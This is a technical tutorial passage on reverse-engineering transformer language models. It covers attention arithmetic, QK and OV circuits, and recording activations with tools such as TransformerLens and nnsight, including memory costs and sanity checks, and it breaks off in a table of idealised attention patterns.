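# Activation Caching and Attention Patterns: First Steps in Reverse-Engineering a Transformer Language Model

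## How a transformer moves information between tokens

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a score to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. GPT-2, GPT-3 and almost every large language model since are transformers. Their engineers wrote the code, so they know each multiplication a model carries out. But they mostly cannot explain why the multiplications lead to one word rather than another, because the numbers involved were learned in training, not chosen by a person. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain this. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

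How fully researchers should hope to reverse-engineer a network depends on their taste and, recently, on how urgently they need results. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) treats the aim of comprehensive reverse engineering as what distinguishes the field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) ties the work to concrete scientific and engineering goals, and warns that many problems must be solved before current methods can deliver most of the hoped-for benefits. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from seeking complete accounts of networks towards safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

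To study a particular behaviour, a researcher usually starts by running the model once on a chosen text, storing the values it computes, and looking at where each attention head took its information from. An attention head is a unit that copies transformed information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The stored values, called activations, change with every input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training. Interpreting activations requires some knowledge of what a transformer computes and in what order.

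### From text to logits

The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word is one token, the fragment "The Eiffel Tower is located in" has six tokens, though a real tokenizer may well split a rare name like "Eiffel" into several.

An embedding matrix then maps each token to a vector, which is the same wherever the token appears. GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and uses vectors of 768 numbers. It adds a second learned vector for the token's position in the text, so "Tower" starts with a different vector in third position than in tenth. Many newer models instead account for position later, when attention compares two tokens.

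The result is the opening state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Six tokens mean six of these vectors side by side. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron", an older and simpler kind of network). At position i, one layer does this:

x_i ← x_i + (attention output at i)

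x_i ← x_i + MLP(x_i)

Each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so after any number of layers the stream equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have written so far. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and the layers pass information to each other only through it. What an early layer writes stays available to later ones unless some layer adds the negative of it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few components do this. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) builds on this persistence, since heads can recover information many layers after it was written at an earlier token.

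The MLP layer multiplies the 768 numbers at one position by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to 768 numbers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes these layers as enriching the stream with new concepts. An MLP layer processes each position separately, so its output at "in" depends only on the vector at "in".

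After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at each position by an unembedding matrix. This gives a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model therefore predicts the next token at all six positions, including what follows "The", but completing the fragment requires only the last prediction.

Elhage and colleagues analyzed a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding feeds directly into the unembedding. Such a model can at best reproduce the statistics of token pairs, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". At the end of the fragment, it can use only the token "in" to predict what comes next. Adding only MLP layers would not help, since they too work within a single position. For the model to rank "Paris" above "Berlin", information about the Eiffel Tower has to move from the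 second or third position to the sixth, and only attention heads can move it.

### One head, worked by hand

An attention head works on pairs of positions. The query position receives information, and the key position is where the information comes from. (Many authors call them destination and source.) Each head has four weight matrices of its own, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. The first three turn the residual stream at a position into a query vector, a key vector and a value vector:

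q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_j = W_K x_j,  v_j = W_V x_j

In GPT-2 small each of these has d = 64 numbers. The head then computes an attention score for query position i and key position j:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

The dot product is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. With d = 64, dividing by 8 keeps the scores moderate even though each is a sum of 64 products.

GPT-2 is a decoder-only model, which means that it reads from left to right and has to predict each token without access to it. A causal mask enforces this. It sets the score to minus infinity wherever the key position comes after the query position. The softmax then turns the scores in a row into attention weights:

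A_ij = e^(s_ij) / Σ_m e^(s_im), with m running over positions 1 to i

Suppose that, at the query position "Tower", some head has a score of 2 for "Eiffel", 1 for "Tower" itself and 0 for "The". The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is what a real head does:

| Key position | Score s | e^s | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Eiffel | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Tower | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
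| is, located, in | −∞ (mask) | 0 | 0 |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 would produce the same three weights. The softmax also exaggerates these differences. If the score for "Eiffel" rose from 2 to 4, its weight would rise from 0.67 to 0.94, leaving about 0.06 for the other two together. Because the weights in a row always sum to 1, a head cannot give every token zero weight.

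The weights say how to mix the value vectors:

r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

Pretend that values have two numbers instead of 64, and let them be (1, 0) for "The", (0, 1) for "Eiffel" and (1, 1) for "Tower". The mixture is then 0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 1), or about (0.33, 0.91). The output matrix W_O expands the mixture to the full width of the residual stream, 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, and the model adds the outcome to the stream at "Tower":

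h_i = W_O r_i

Repeating this for every query position gives the head's attention pattern, a table with a row for each query position and a column for each key position. The fragment's table is six by six. The mask makes every cell above the diagonal zero, and the top row has a single weight of 1 because "The" can attend only to itself. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a guide to an open-source library for this kind of research, runs GPT-2 small on a 33-token sentence and gets 12 tables of 33 by 33 for the first layer, one per head. The model has 144 heads across its 12 layers, so any text yields 144 tables.

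### Where a head attends and what it copies

Set out like this, a head looks like one long calculation. Elhage and colleagues rearranged it, without altering any result, so that it falls into two parts. Put the definitions of query and key into the score, and the definition of the value into the output:

s_ij = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j / √d

h_i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The four matrices act in pairs. The product W_Qᵀ W_K is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product W_O W_V is the OV circuit, which determines what the head reads from one position and writes at another. The OV circuit can linearly transform the information it moves. In GPT-2 small, both products are 768 by 768 matrices, but their rank is at most 64, so each head can read from and write to only a small part of the residual stream.

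Nanda explains in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that queries, keys and values are intermediate results. If we double every number in W_Q and halve every number in W_K, the head behaves exactly as before, although every query and key vector has changed. The individual entries of a query vector are therefore poor targets for interpretation, unlike the attention pattern and the head's output, which this rescaling doesn't change.

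The split also limits what a head can do. The query position affects how much weight each key position gets, but not what the head copies from it. Suppose a head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and copies the same thing each time, so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors, which they call bugs, in small models they had trained with attention layers and no MLP layers.

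One of their thought experiments illustrates the division. Suppose we run an attention-only model, record every attention pattern, and then run it again with the patterns frozen at the recorded values. Layer normalization aside (discussed below), the logits are now a linear function of the tokens, so the only complicated part of a head is how it computes its pattern.

Even a linear circuit can be hard to understand. In a one-layer model, multiplying out a head's OV circuit gives a table of each attended token's effect on the logit of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries for a single head. Elhage and colleagues summarised such tables with a statistic that measures whether a head tends to raise the logits of the tokens it attends to. By that measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one of their models were copying heads. They consider the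 statistic strong evidence of copying, but not proof.

### Why head outputs add up

The paper that introduced the transformer describes an attention layer differently. It stacks the mixtures r from all the heads into one long vector and multiplies that by one large output matrix. But cut the large matrix into blocks, one per head, and the product turns into a sum:

W_O [r¹, r², …, r¹²] = W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r² + … + W_O¹² r¹²

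(The superscripts number the heads.) Programmers use the single large multiplication because it runs faster on a graphics processor. The sum is far more useful for interpretation because it keeps each head's output separate, so a researcher can store, inspect or remove one output without changing the other eleven in the layer.

The final residual stream is the sum of the embedding, every head output and every MLP output, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Because the unembedding is linear, multiplying the whole stream by the unembedding matrix gives the same logits as multiplying each part separately and adding the results. We can therefore ask how much head L9H6 (layer 9, head 6, both counted from zero) added directly to the logit for "Paris".

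Layer normalization complicates this slightly. Before each attention layer, each MLP layer and the unembedding, GPT-2 centres the vector at every position, divides it by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Everything except the division is a fixed operation that one can fold into the neighbouring weights. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so one head's output affects how all the other outputs are scaled. The usual remedy, which Ferrando and colleagues also describe, is to treat the divisor as a constant. This is fine for adding up each output's contribution in a completed run, but less reliable for predicting what the model would do without a head's output, because removing that output would also change the divisor.

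### How heads build on each other

All heads read from and write to the same residual stream, so a head in layer 5 can use what a head in layer 2 wrote. This is called composition, and it can happen through the query, the key or the value. Nanda illustrates all three with a hypothetical example about the Eiffel Tower.

In Q-composition, an earlier component's output shapes a later head's query. For example, an early component has recorded at "in" that the previous word was "located" and that a place should come next, and the later head's query at "in" uses this information. In K-composition, earlier output shapes the key. A component has marked "Tower" as the last token of a proper noun, and later positions attend to "Tower" because of that mark. In V-composition, earlier output is part of what the head moves. The stream at "Tower" already contains "is in Paris", and the head moves that to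 "in".

Q- and K-composition change the later head's attention pattern, but V-composition does not. Two heads linked by V-composition act like a single extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV circuit is the product of their OV circuits. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers that could form virtual heads, not counting chains of three.

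Elhage and colleagues tested whether heads compose this way in a two-layer attention-only model that nobody had designed to do so. For each pair of heads, they multiplied the OV circuit of the earlier head by the matrices of the later one and compared the size of the product with the sizes of its factors. A relatively large product means that the later head reads from the part of the stream where the earlier head writes. They first reported that the only significant composition was K-composition with a single first-layer head, which mostly attends to the previous token. Several second-layer heads relied on it. These were induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it.

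They later found a bug in the code behind that measurement. In the corrected figure, the previous-token head has the same role, but there is more composition than they had thought, and two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. V-composition looked minor in a separate test, where removing all paths through two successive heads had little effect on the model's performance. The model was very small, though, and they expected virtual heads to matter more in larger ones.

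Attention patterns need careful interpretation mainly because of composition, in which later layers use the output of earlier ones. When a head in a late layer attends to "Tower", it reads whatever the residual stream holds at that position by then, and most of that may be information added by earlier layers.

### Why researchers start with attention

Attention is the only step in a transformer that moves information between positions. If a prediction depends on an earlier word, at least one head must have moved information from that word's position, and its attention pattern records this, which is reason enough to examine attention patterns.

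The attention pattern is also easier to read than most activations, because each weight is a number between 0 and 1 that belongs to a known pair of tokens. The 768 numbers of the residual stream have no such labels. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave identically even though every one of those numbers had changed. MLP neurons do not permit this rotation, so in principle they should be easier to read, but Elhage and colleagues had much less success with them and built their framework on attention-only models partly for that reason.

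Studying attention alone leaves out much of a transformer. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues say that even less than the remaining third can be understood from attention alone, because many heads feed into MLP layers or read from them. Researchers have also long disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's output at all.

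## Recording the activations of one run

In ordinary use, a transformer returns its logits and discards almost all the intermediate values it computed. GPU memory is scarce, so the software reuses the space that held one layer's queries, keys and attention weights as soon as a later layer needs it. A researcher who wants to look at these values has to save them during the run.

### Hooks and the activation cache

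A hook is a function attached to a named point in the model. When the calculation reaches that point, the software passes the current activation to the hook. The hook can store the activation, print its shape or add it to a running average, and the run is unchanged unless the hook returns a value. A returned value replaces the activation, and researchers use this to test what a component does.

PyTorch, the library used to write most language models, has hooks of its own, which attach to modules, the blocks of code that make up a model. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, point out that these hooks typically show only a module's inputs and outputs. An attention pattern often exists only inside the attention module, so these hooks cannot record it. TransformerLens gets around this by wrapping each activation,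 rather than each module, in a hook point.

The library's `run_with_cache` method uses these points to record a whole run:

1. It splits the text into tokens and, by default, puts a start token in front of them.
2. It attaches a small storing function to every hook point, or only to the points the researcher has selected.
3. It runs the model once. Each function saves the activation at its point under the point's name.
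4. It removes the functions.
5. It returns the model's output along with the saved activations, which together form the activation cache.

The fourth step is easy to overlook. Hooks are attached to the model rather than to a single run, so they stay in place until something removes them. If a researcher's own hook crashes halfway through a run, it can remain attached and distort every later result. The `reset_hooks()` method removes leftover hooks.

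In the current version of the library, a full recording of GPT-2 small takes a few lines:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()   # older names and weight processing

text = "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog"
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(text)
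pattern = cache["blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern"]
```

Often the researcher needs only one kind of activation from one layer. The next call keeps the patterns of layer 0 and stops before layer 1, which saves both memory and time:

```python
name = "blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern"
_, small_cache = model.run_with_cache(
    text, names_filter=[name], stop_at_layer=1)
```

The activation cache is different from the key-value cache, which exists only to speed up text generation. A model generates text one token at a time, and at each step its heads use the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. These do not change, so the software stores them instead of recomputing them. The key-value cache does not hold queries, attention weights or the residual stream.

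When the model generates text with a key-value cache, it processes only the newest token at each step, so hooks record a single row of each head's attention pattern. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, the reference page for the current version, says that the `generate` method can return an ordinary activation cache for the prompt and the generated text by running the finished text through the model once more.

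### Names and shapes

The example sentence has nine words, each one token, so with the start token there are ten positions. These are the main activations that TransformerLens stores for layer 0. Each name begins with `blocks.0.`, and the names for other layers differ only in the layer number.

| Name | Shape | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `hook_resid_pre` | [1, 10, 768] | Residual stream entering the layer |
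| `attn.hook_q`, `hook_k`, `hook_v` | [1, 10, 12, 64] each | Queries, keys and values of the 12 heads |
| `attn.hook_attn_scores` | [1, 12, 10, 10] | Attention scores, before the softmax |
| `attn.hook_pattern` | [1, 12, 10, 10] | Attention weights |
| `attn.hook_z` | [1, 10, 12, 64] | Each head's mixture of values |
| `hook_attn_out` | [1, 10, 768] | Sum of the 12 head outputs |
| `hook_resid_mid` | [1, 10, 768] | Residual stream between attention and MLP |
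| `mlp.hook_pre`, `hook_post` | [1, 10, 3072] each | MLP neurons before and after the non-linear function |
| `hook_mlp_out` | [1, 10, 768] | MLP output |
| `hook_resid_post` | [1, 10, 768] | Residual stream leaving the layer |

The leading 1 is the batch size, the number of texts in the run. For most activations, the next dimension is the token position. Scores and patterns are instead indexed by batch, head, query position and key position, in that order. Counting from zero, "fox" is at position 4 and "dog" at 9, so `pattern[0, 7, 9, 4]` is the weight that head L0H7 gives to "fox" at the query position "dog".

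The list does not include the separate outputs of the heads, each 768 numbers wide. By default the library stores only their sum, because twelve separate outputs take twelve times the space. A researcher can set the library to store them as well, which uses considerably more GPU memory, or compute them afterwards by multiplying each head's entry in `hook_z` by that head's output matrix.

One layer of this run produces about 148,000 numbers, including the layer-normalization values that the library also stores. At 4 bytes per number, all 12 layers take about 7 megabytes, which is small enough that there is no reason to store only some of the activations.

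### How much memory a recording takes

Longer texts change this, because a pattern has an entry for every pair of positions. Take a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, run on 8,192 tokens at 2 bytes a number:

patterns: 32 × 32 × 8,192 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 137 GB

one residual vector per layer and position: 32 × 8,192 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 2.1 GB

The attention patterns alone would not fit in the 80 GB of memory on an Nvidia H100, the GPU on which Yu and colleagues ran their main tests, even with no model loaded. Nearly half of the entries are the zeros above the diagonal, but an ordinary array stores those too. Keeping the scores as well would double the memory needed. The key-value cache for the same text would take about 4.3 GB if every head had its own keys and values.

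Attention patterns take more space than the residual stream once the number of tokens exceeds the width of a head, because the ratio of their sizes is the first number divided by the second. Heads in this model are 128 numbers wide, so at 8,192 tokens the patterns take 64 times as much space. In GPT-2 small, where heads are 64 numbers wide, the two are equal at 64 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph.

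Residual vectors are small enough to store even for large models. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) calculate the storage needed for a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B. For 1,500 tokens, one vector per layer and position takes 1.97 GB, and saving the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream takes about 5.9 GB. Their system spreads the model over four GPUs and saves only the newest token's vectors at each step of generation, so it never has to run the text a second time.

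Besides filtering by name and stopping early, a researcher can pass `device="cpu"` to move the recorded values into the computer's main memory. A hook can also reduce an activation before storing it. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team did this with an in-house tool of the same name. To find the texts that activate each MLP neuron most strongly, they may run millions of examples through a model. Their hook keeps a running list of each neuron's ten highest activations and discards the rest. They estimate that sending back the full activations each time would make the job orders of magnitude slower.

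### Why fast attention code never stores the pattern

Many models today never hold a complete attention pattern in memory, so a hook cannot read one. The plain method, called eager attention, computes the whole table of scores and writes it to the GPU's main memory. It then reads the table back for the softmax, writes the weights, and reads those again to mix the values. With long texts, moving these tables takes much of the time. Fused code combines the steps into one GPU routine. FlashAttention, the best-known example, processes the key positions in blocks small enough for the fast on-chip memory and keeps only running totals.

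The invented head from the previous section shows why this works. At the query position "Tower", its scores were 0 for "The", 2 for "Eiffel" and 1 for "Tower", and the values were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The fused method goes through them like this:

| Key position | e^s | Running sum of e^s | Running sum of e^s × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | 1.00 | (1.00, 0) |
| Eiffel | 7.39 | 8.39 | (1.00, 7.39) |
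| Tower | 2.72 | 11.11 | (3.72, 10.11) |

Dividing the last pair by 11.11 gives (0.33, 0.91), the same mixture as before. But the weights 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 never appeared. They could not have, because each depends on the total of 11.11, and by the time the total is known the code has discarded the individual terms. (Real code handles many positions at once and subtracts the largest score so far, to keep the exponentials from overflowing.)

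FlashAttention's result is exact, apart from rounding. Singh (2026) notes in *Not All Attention Is Equal* that its arithmetic still grows with the square of the text's length, while its memory use grows only in proportion to the length. PyTorch has its own fused routines. According to *Causal masking hint*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, PyTorch's attention module can switch to one when the caller does not ask for the attention weights, probably because a fused routine has no weights to return.

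To read patterns, then, a researcher usually has to switch to eager attention. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the researcher does this with the `attn_implementation` setting when loading the model. Eager attention is slower, and at 8,192 tokens it builds a 134-megabyte table for every head. For a prompt of a few dozen tokens, neither the slowdown nor the memory use matters much.

Yu and colleagues checked which activations can still be read when a model runs fused code. They built DMI-Lib, a system for recording activations from models in live use, and tested its hooks one by one on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. They could read the residual stream, the queries, keys and values, each head's mixture of values, the attention output, the MLP activations and the logits, but not the attention scores or patterns.

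They also compared the model's output with and without each hook. In 32-bit arithmetic, the outputs were identical to the last bit. In 16-bit arithmetic, they were identical for most hooks, but recording the queries or keys changed the output slightly, even though the hooks only read values. This happened because a hook forces the GPU to write the value out in the model's storage format, while fused code would have kept it at higher precision.

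DMI-Lib copies each activation to a buffer on the GPU, and a separate process moves it to main memory while the model keeps running. With seven hooks per layer, none on attention patterns, DMI-Lib slowed three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters by 0.4% to 6.8%. PyTorch's own hooks slowed the same work by 34% to 60%, and nnsight, a research tool discussed below, slowed it by 54% to 71%.

To record everything, Yu and colleagues switched to eager attention and turned on all 325 hooks, including those for attention patterns, while the model read prompts without generating text. Runs took roughly seven to eight times as long as without recording. PyTorch's hooks were only slightly slower, at about nine times. The bottleneck was the bandwidth between the GPU and main memory, which better software cannot increase. The patterns probably caused much of the delay because they are so large, but the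 test did not measure their effect separately.

A researcher can get attention patterns without eager attention by saving the queries and keys, which remain readable and fully determine the patterns, and computing the weights later. In the example with 8,192 tokens, all the queries and keys take about 4.3 GB, compared with 137 GB for the patterns, and the researcher can then rebuild one head's pattern at a time. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for models running on vLLM, a popular engine for serving language models. The tool can also save only the last token's query, which is enough to rebuild the bottom row of each pattern, the row that matters for predicting the next token. The calculation must repeat everything the model does to its attention scores. For example, if the model encodes position by rotating queries and keys, the calculation must use the rotated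 vectors.

### Other kinds of attention layer

In GPT-2, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to shrink the key-value cache. In *Annotated LLama*, a commented version of the Llama code, the key and value matrices produce vectors for fewer heads than the query matrix does. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads in each layer, so four query heads share each set of keys and values. Each query head still computes its own attention weights, so there are 32 patterns per layer. But the cached keys and values have 8 entries on the head axis where the queries have 32, and code written for GPT-2 may fail on them. Heads in a group also share the same value vector at each position, but they differ in how they weight the positions and in how their output matrices transform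 the weighted sum.

In a sliding-window layer, each position can attend only to a fixed number of recent positions, so the attention pattern is a band along the diagonal. With a window of 1,024, position 5,000 can attend only to positions 3,977 to 5,000. Zeros outside the band come from the model's design and are not evidence about what the head has learned. Information from further back can still reach a position, but only in stages across several layers or through layers that have no window.

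Linear attention goes further and drops the softmax. In its simplest form, a head keeps a matrix S that summarises everything so far, and updates it at each position:

S_i = S_(i−1) + φ(k_i) v_iᵀ

output at i = φ(q_i)ᵀ S_i

Here φ is a fixed function applied to queries and keys, and some versions also divide the output by a normalizing term. The model never compares a query with individual earlier keys, so there is no attention pattern to record. Calculating φ(q_i) · φ(k_j) for each pair afterwards gives a similar table, but its rows need not sum to 1 and, depending on φ, its entries can be negative. State-space layers such as Mamba also carry a running summary, in which older contributions fade at a rate that depends on the input. In both cases it is natural to record the summary, together with the layer's inputs and outputs.

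Some models mix these layers with ordinary attention. In TransformerLens, the method `layer_types()` lists what each layer of such a hybrid contains. A request for QK or OV circuits returns only those of the attention layers, with a warning. A circuit's position in the returned list then no longer matches its layer's number in the model, so it is easy to mislabel a head.

### Tools for recording, from Garcon to TransformerLens 3

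Anthropic's Garcon already had most of the ideas in today's tools. Researchers there wanted to examine models too large for one computer, so they couldn't follow the usual practice of loading a model in a notebook and attaching PyTorch hooks. Garcon ran the model on a server. A researcher connected from a notebook, chose from named "probe points", and sent the functions to attach there. Elhage and colleagues reported in December 2021 that the team used Garcon for essentially all its interpretability work. Anthropic published a description of it but not the code.

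Nanda, one of Garcon's authors, then left Anthropic and found that researchers outside the big companies had very few tools of this kind. He built TransformerLens in response, and its demo notebook credits Garcon as the main inspiration. Garcon's probe points became hook points in TransformerLens.

The library's developers originally rewrote every model in a single common form with shared names, so code written for one model worked on the others. But each new architecture needed its own conversion, and any difference from the original could introduce hidden errors. In April, Larson (2026) announced a different approach in *TransformerLens 3.0*. The new version runs Hugging Face's own code and wraps it in an adapter that maps the model's parts to the common names. It launched with support for 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.

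Old code still runs. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the residual stream entering layer 0 is now officially named `blocks.0.hook_in`, but the old name, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, returns the same array. Larson plans to remove the original loading method in the next major version. A run can still stop at a chosen layer but can no longer start from one, because Hugging Face's code now controls the loop over layers.

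nnsight wraps existing models too, and it works with any PyTorch model. The researcher writes ordinary Python inside a `trace` block, as if every internal value were already available, and marks the values to keep with `.save()`. The software then carries out these instructions as the model reaches each point. If the researcher adds `remote=True`, the same code runs on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that keeps large models loaded. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, in *NNsight and NDIF*, show what this saves. On a researcher's own cluster, setup time grows almost in proportion to the size of the model, because the weights have to load first. On NDIF they are already in place. *eDIF* (2025) describes a project to build a compatible service in Europe.

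One inconvenience of nnsight is that it inherits Hugging Face's naming, which varies from model to model. GPT-2's layers are at `transformer.h` and Llama's at `model.layers`. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, presents a thin layer on top of nnsight that gives the parts of each model the same names. It also gives direct access to attention patterns, as this example adapted from nnterp's *Advanced Features* shows:

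```python
from nnterp import StandardizedTransformer

gpt2 = StandardizedTransformer("gpt2", enable_attention_probs=True)
with gpt2.trace("The Eiffel Tower is located in"):
    layer_5_patterns = gpt2.attention_probabilities[5].save()
```

The extra argument when loading the model switches it to eager attention. The access depends on the name of a variable inside Hugging Face's code, so a new release can break it, and some models do not support it yet.

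Working on the original code has its own risks, and Dumas gives an example. In version 4.54 of the Transformers library, Llama and Qwen layers began returning a plain array instead of a tuple with the array as its first element. Existing experiments that took the first element still ran without an error, but they now got the activations for only the first text in the batch. nnterp tests each model when loading it and caught the change on the day it appeared.

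vLLM Hook and DMI-Lib are for models that are already serving users, where delays cost money. Yu and colleagues found vLLM Hook unusable even at one request per second, since users waited 10 to 15 times as long for the first token. But they published in May, and Ko and colleagues released a redesigned version in November. It preserves an optimization that the earlier one had blocked, and they say it slows generation only slightly.

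TransformerLens is the easiest choice for a first look at GPT-2 small because most published tutorials and examples use its names. nnsight makes more sense for a model that doesn't fit on the researcher's own hardware.

### What weight processing changes

Two correct recordings of the same model on the same text can contain different numbers. By default, older versions of TransformerLens rewrote a model's weights on loading, to make them easier to analyse without changing the model's predictions. Version 3 leaves the weights alone unless the researcher calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, as in the code above. The call makes four changes by default:

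| Change to the weights | Cached values that change | Values that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fold layer normalization's learned scale and shift into the next matrix | The output of layer normalization | Queries, keys, patterns, residual stream, logits |
| Centre everything that writes to the residual stream | Residual stream, attention output and MLP output, each by its own mean | Queries, keys, patterns, MLP neurons, logits |
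| Fold the value biases into the output bias | Values, and each head's mixture of them | Patterns, the attention layer's total output |
| Centre the unembedding | All the logits at a position, by the same amount | Probabilities, logit differences |

Centring the weights is harmless in GPT-2 because layer normalization subtracts the mean anyway. It would change the computation in Llama and other models whose normalization skips that subtraction.

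The formulas in the previous section left out the bias, a constant vector that GPT-2 adds to every value. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so its weighted average of the values contains the bias exactly once, wherever the head attends. The library can therefore fold the value biases, which means removing them from the values and adding their effect to the layer's output.

The four changes do not affect attention patterns, apart from rounding, so a researcher can compare patterns with published ones without knowing which settings the other researcher used. Comparing the size of a residual vector, a single head's output or a raw logit does require knowing those settings.

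They matter most when splitting a logit into contributions from different components. In the original weights, the learned scale of the final layer normalization sits between a head's output and the unembedding, and leaving it out gives misleading results. Folding avoids this by making the scale part of the unembedding.

Folding also reveals a preference for some tokens that is present in the original weights but harder to see there. The final layer normalization in GPT-2 small has a learned shift, which folding turns into a fixed bonus or penalty for every token in the vocabulary. Common tokens such as "the" get a large bonus, and rare ones get a penalty. "John" gets 2.90 and "Mary" gets 1.60, so with everything else equal, GPT-2 small gives "John" about 3.7 times the probability of "Mary" before any head has contributed. Anyone studying how the model chooses between two names has to allow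 for this preference, for example by using each name as the right answer equally often.

### Checking a recording

A faulty recording rarely causes an error message. The array still has the right shape and the heat map looks plausible, so the mistake can enter the analysis unnoticed. A few checks catch most problems.

Every row of an attention pattern should sum to 1. If the rows do not, the array may contain scores instead of weights, its axes may be in an unexpected order, or the model may still be in training mode, in which some models set some weights to zero at random. nnterp runs this test automatically when a user turns on access to attention patterns.

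The causal mask should also make every weight above the diagonal zero. A pattern can pass the first test and fail this one, as a user of Hugging Face's library reported in *Why are Llama2 attention weights not lower triangular?*, a thread on the company's forum. The user ran Llama 2 on "Cats chase dogs", which came to six tokens, and printed the pattern of the first head in the first layer. The top row should have been a 1 followed by five zeros, but it was 0.35, 0.20, 0.04, 0.12, 0.03 and 0.26. The row sums to 1, so it passes the first test, even though about 65% of the weight is on tokens that the model should not have been able to use.

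The forum reply attributed the problem to the fused attention code that the library used by default. Such code can apply the causal mask internally, so the library had apparently not supplied one for the weights it returned. For the first layer, one can repair the table by deleting the entries above the diagonal and rescaling each row to sum to 1. The second row, which began 0.37 and 0.37, becomes roughly 0.50 and 0.50. Later layers cannot be repaired this way if the mask was missing from the run itself and not just from the returned table, because their inputs would already contain information from later tokens.

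The same library later had a mask error, described in a correction titled *In Llama4 fix wrongly inverted causal attention mask when using SDPA implementation*. The code stored the mask as numbers, with 0 for allowed positions and a huge negative number for forbidden ones. It then converted these to true and false for a fused PyTorch routine in which "true" means allowed. Since 0 converts to false and any other number to true, the mask came out inverted. The error affected only the fused version, so a researcher who switched to eager attention to look at the patterns could have found nothing wrong with them.

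Two further tests cover such cases without needing an attention pattern. One is to run the text with both eager and fused attention and compare the logits, which should agree up to rounding. The other is to change the last token and run the text again. The residual stream at every earlier position should stay the same. If it changes, information is flowing from the last token to earlier positions.

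The last check is whether the recording includes a start token. TransformerLens adds one by default, even for models trained without one, because many heads attend to the first position when no other position is relevant. Without a start token, that attention falls on the first word of the text and can look meaningful. Not every tool adds one. In nnsight's own GPT-2 example, the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" produces ten positions, because the tokenizer splits "Eiffel" into three tokens and adds no start token. TransformerLens would produce eleven by default, with "Tower" at position 5, not 4.

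## Reading attention patterns and scoring every head

A run of GPT-2 small produces 144 attention patterns, one per head. Researchers usually start by looking at some of them, and many have one of a few recognisable shapes. Inspecting every pattern by eye is slow, and many models now have a thousand heads or more, so the next step is to write a formula that scores how closely a pattern matches a given shape, and compute that score for every head.

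### How to read a pattern

Each row of a pattern belongs to the query token labelled at its left edge, and the columns with large weights show which tokens it attends to most. Reading down a column shows which later positions received information from that column's token. Because of the causal mask, the top row has one usable cell, and the last row is the only one with every cell usable.

This makes weights in different rows hard to compare. A head that divides its attention evenly gives each token a weight of 0.5 in the second row and 0.01 in the hundredth. So a weight of 0.5 indicates a strong preference near the bottom of the pattern, but may not indicate any preference near the top.

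The example text is a start token followed by "cat pen sky cat pen sky". The table marks which token each of five idealised heads would attend to: the first token (F), the current token (C), the previous token (P), an earlier copy of the current token (D, for duplicate), and the token after that earlier copy (I, for induction).

| Query ↓ Key → | start | cat | pen | sky | cat | pen | sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
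| start | F C | | | | | | |
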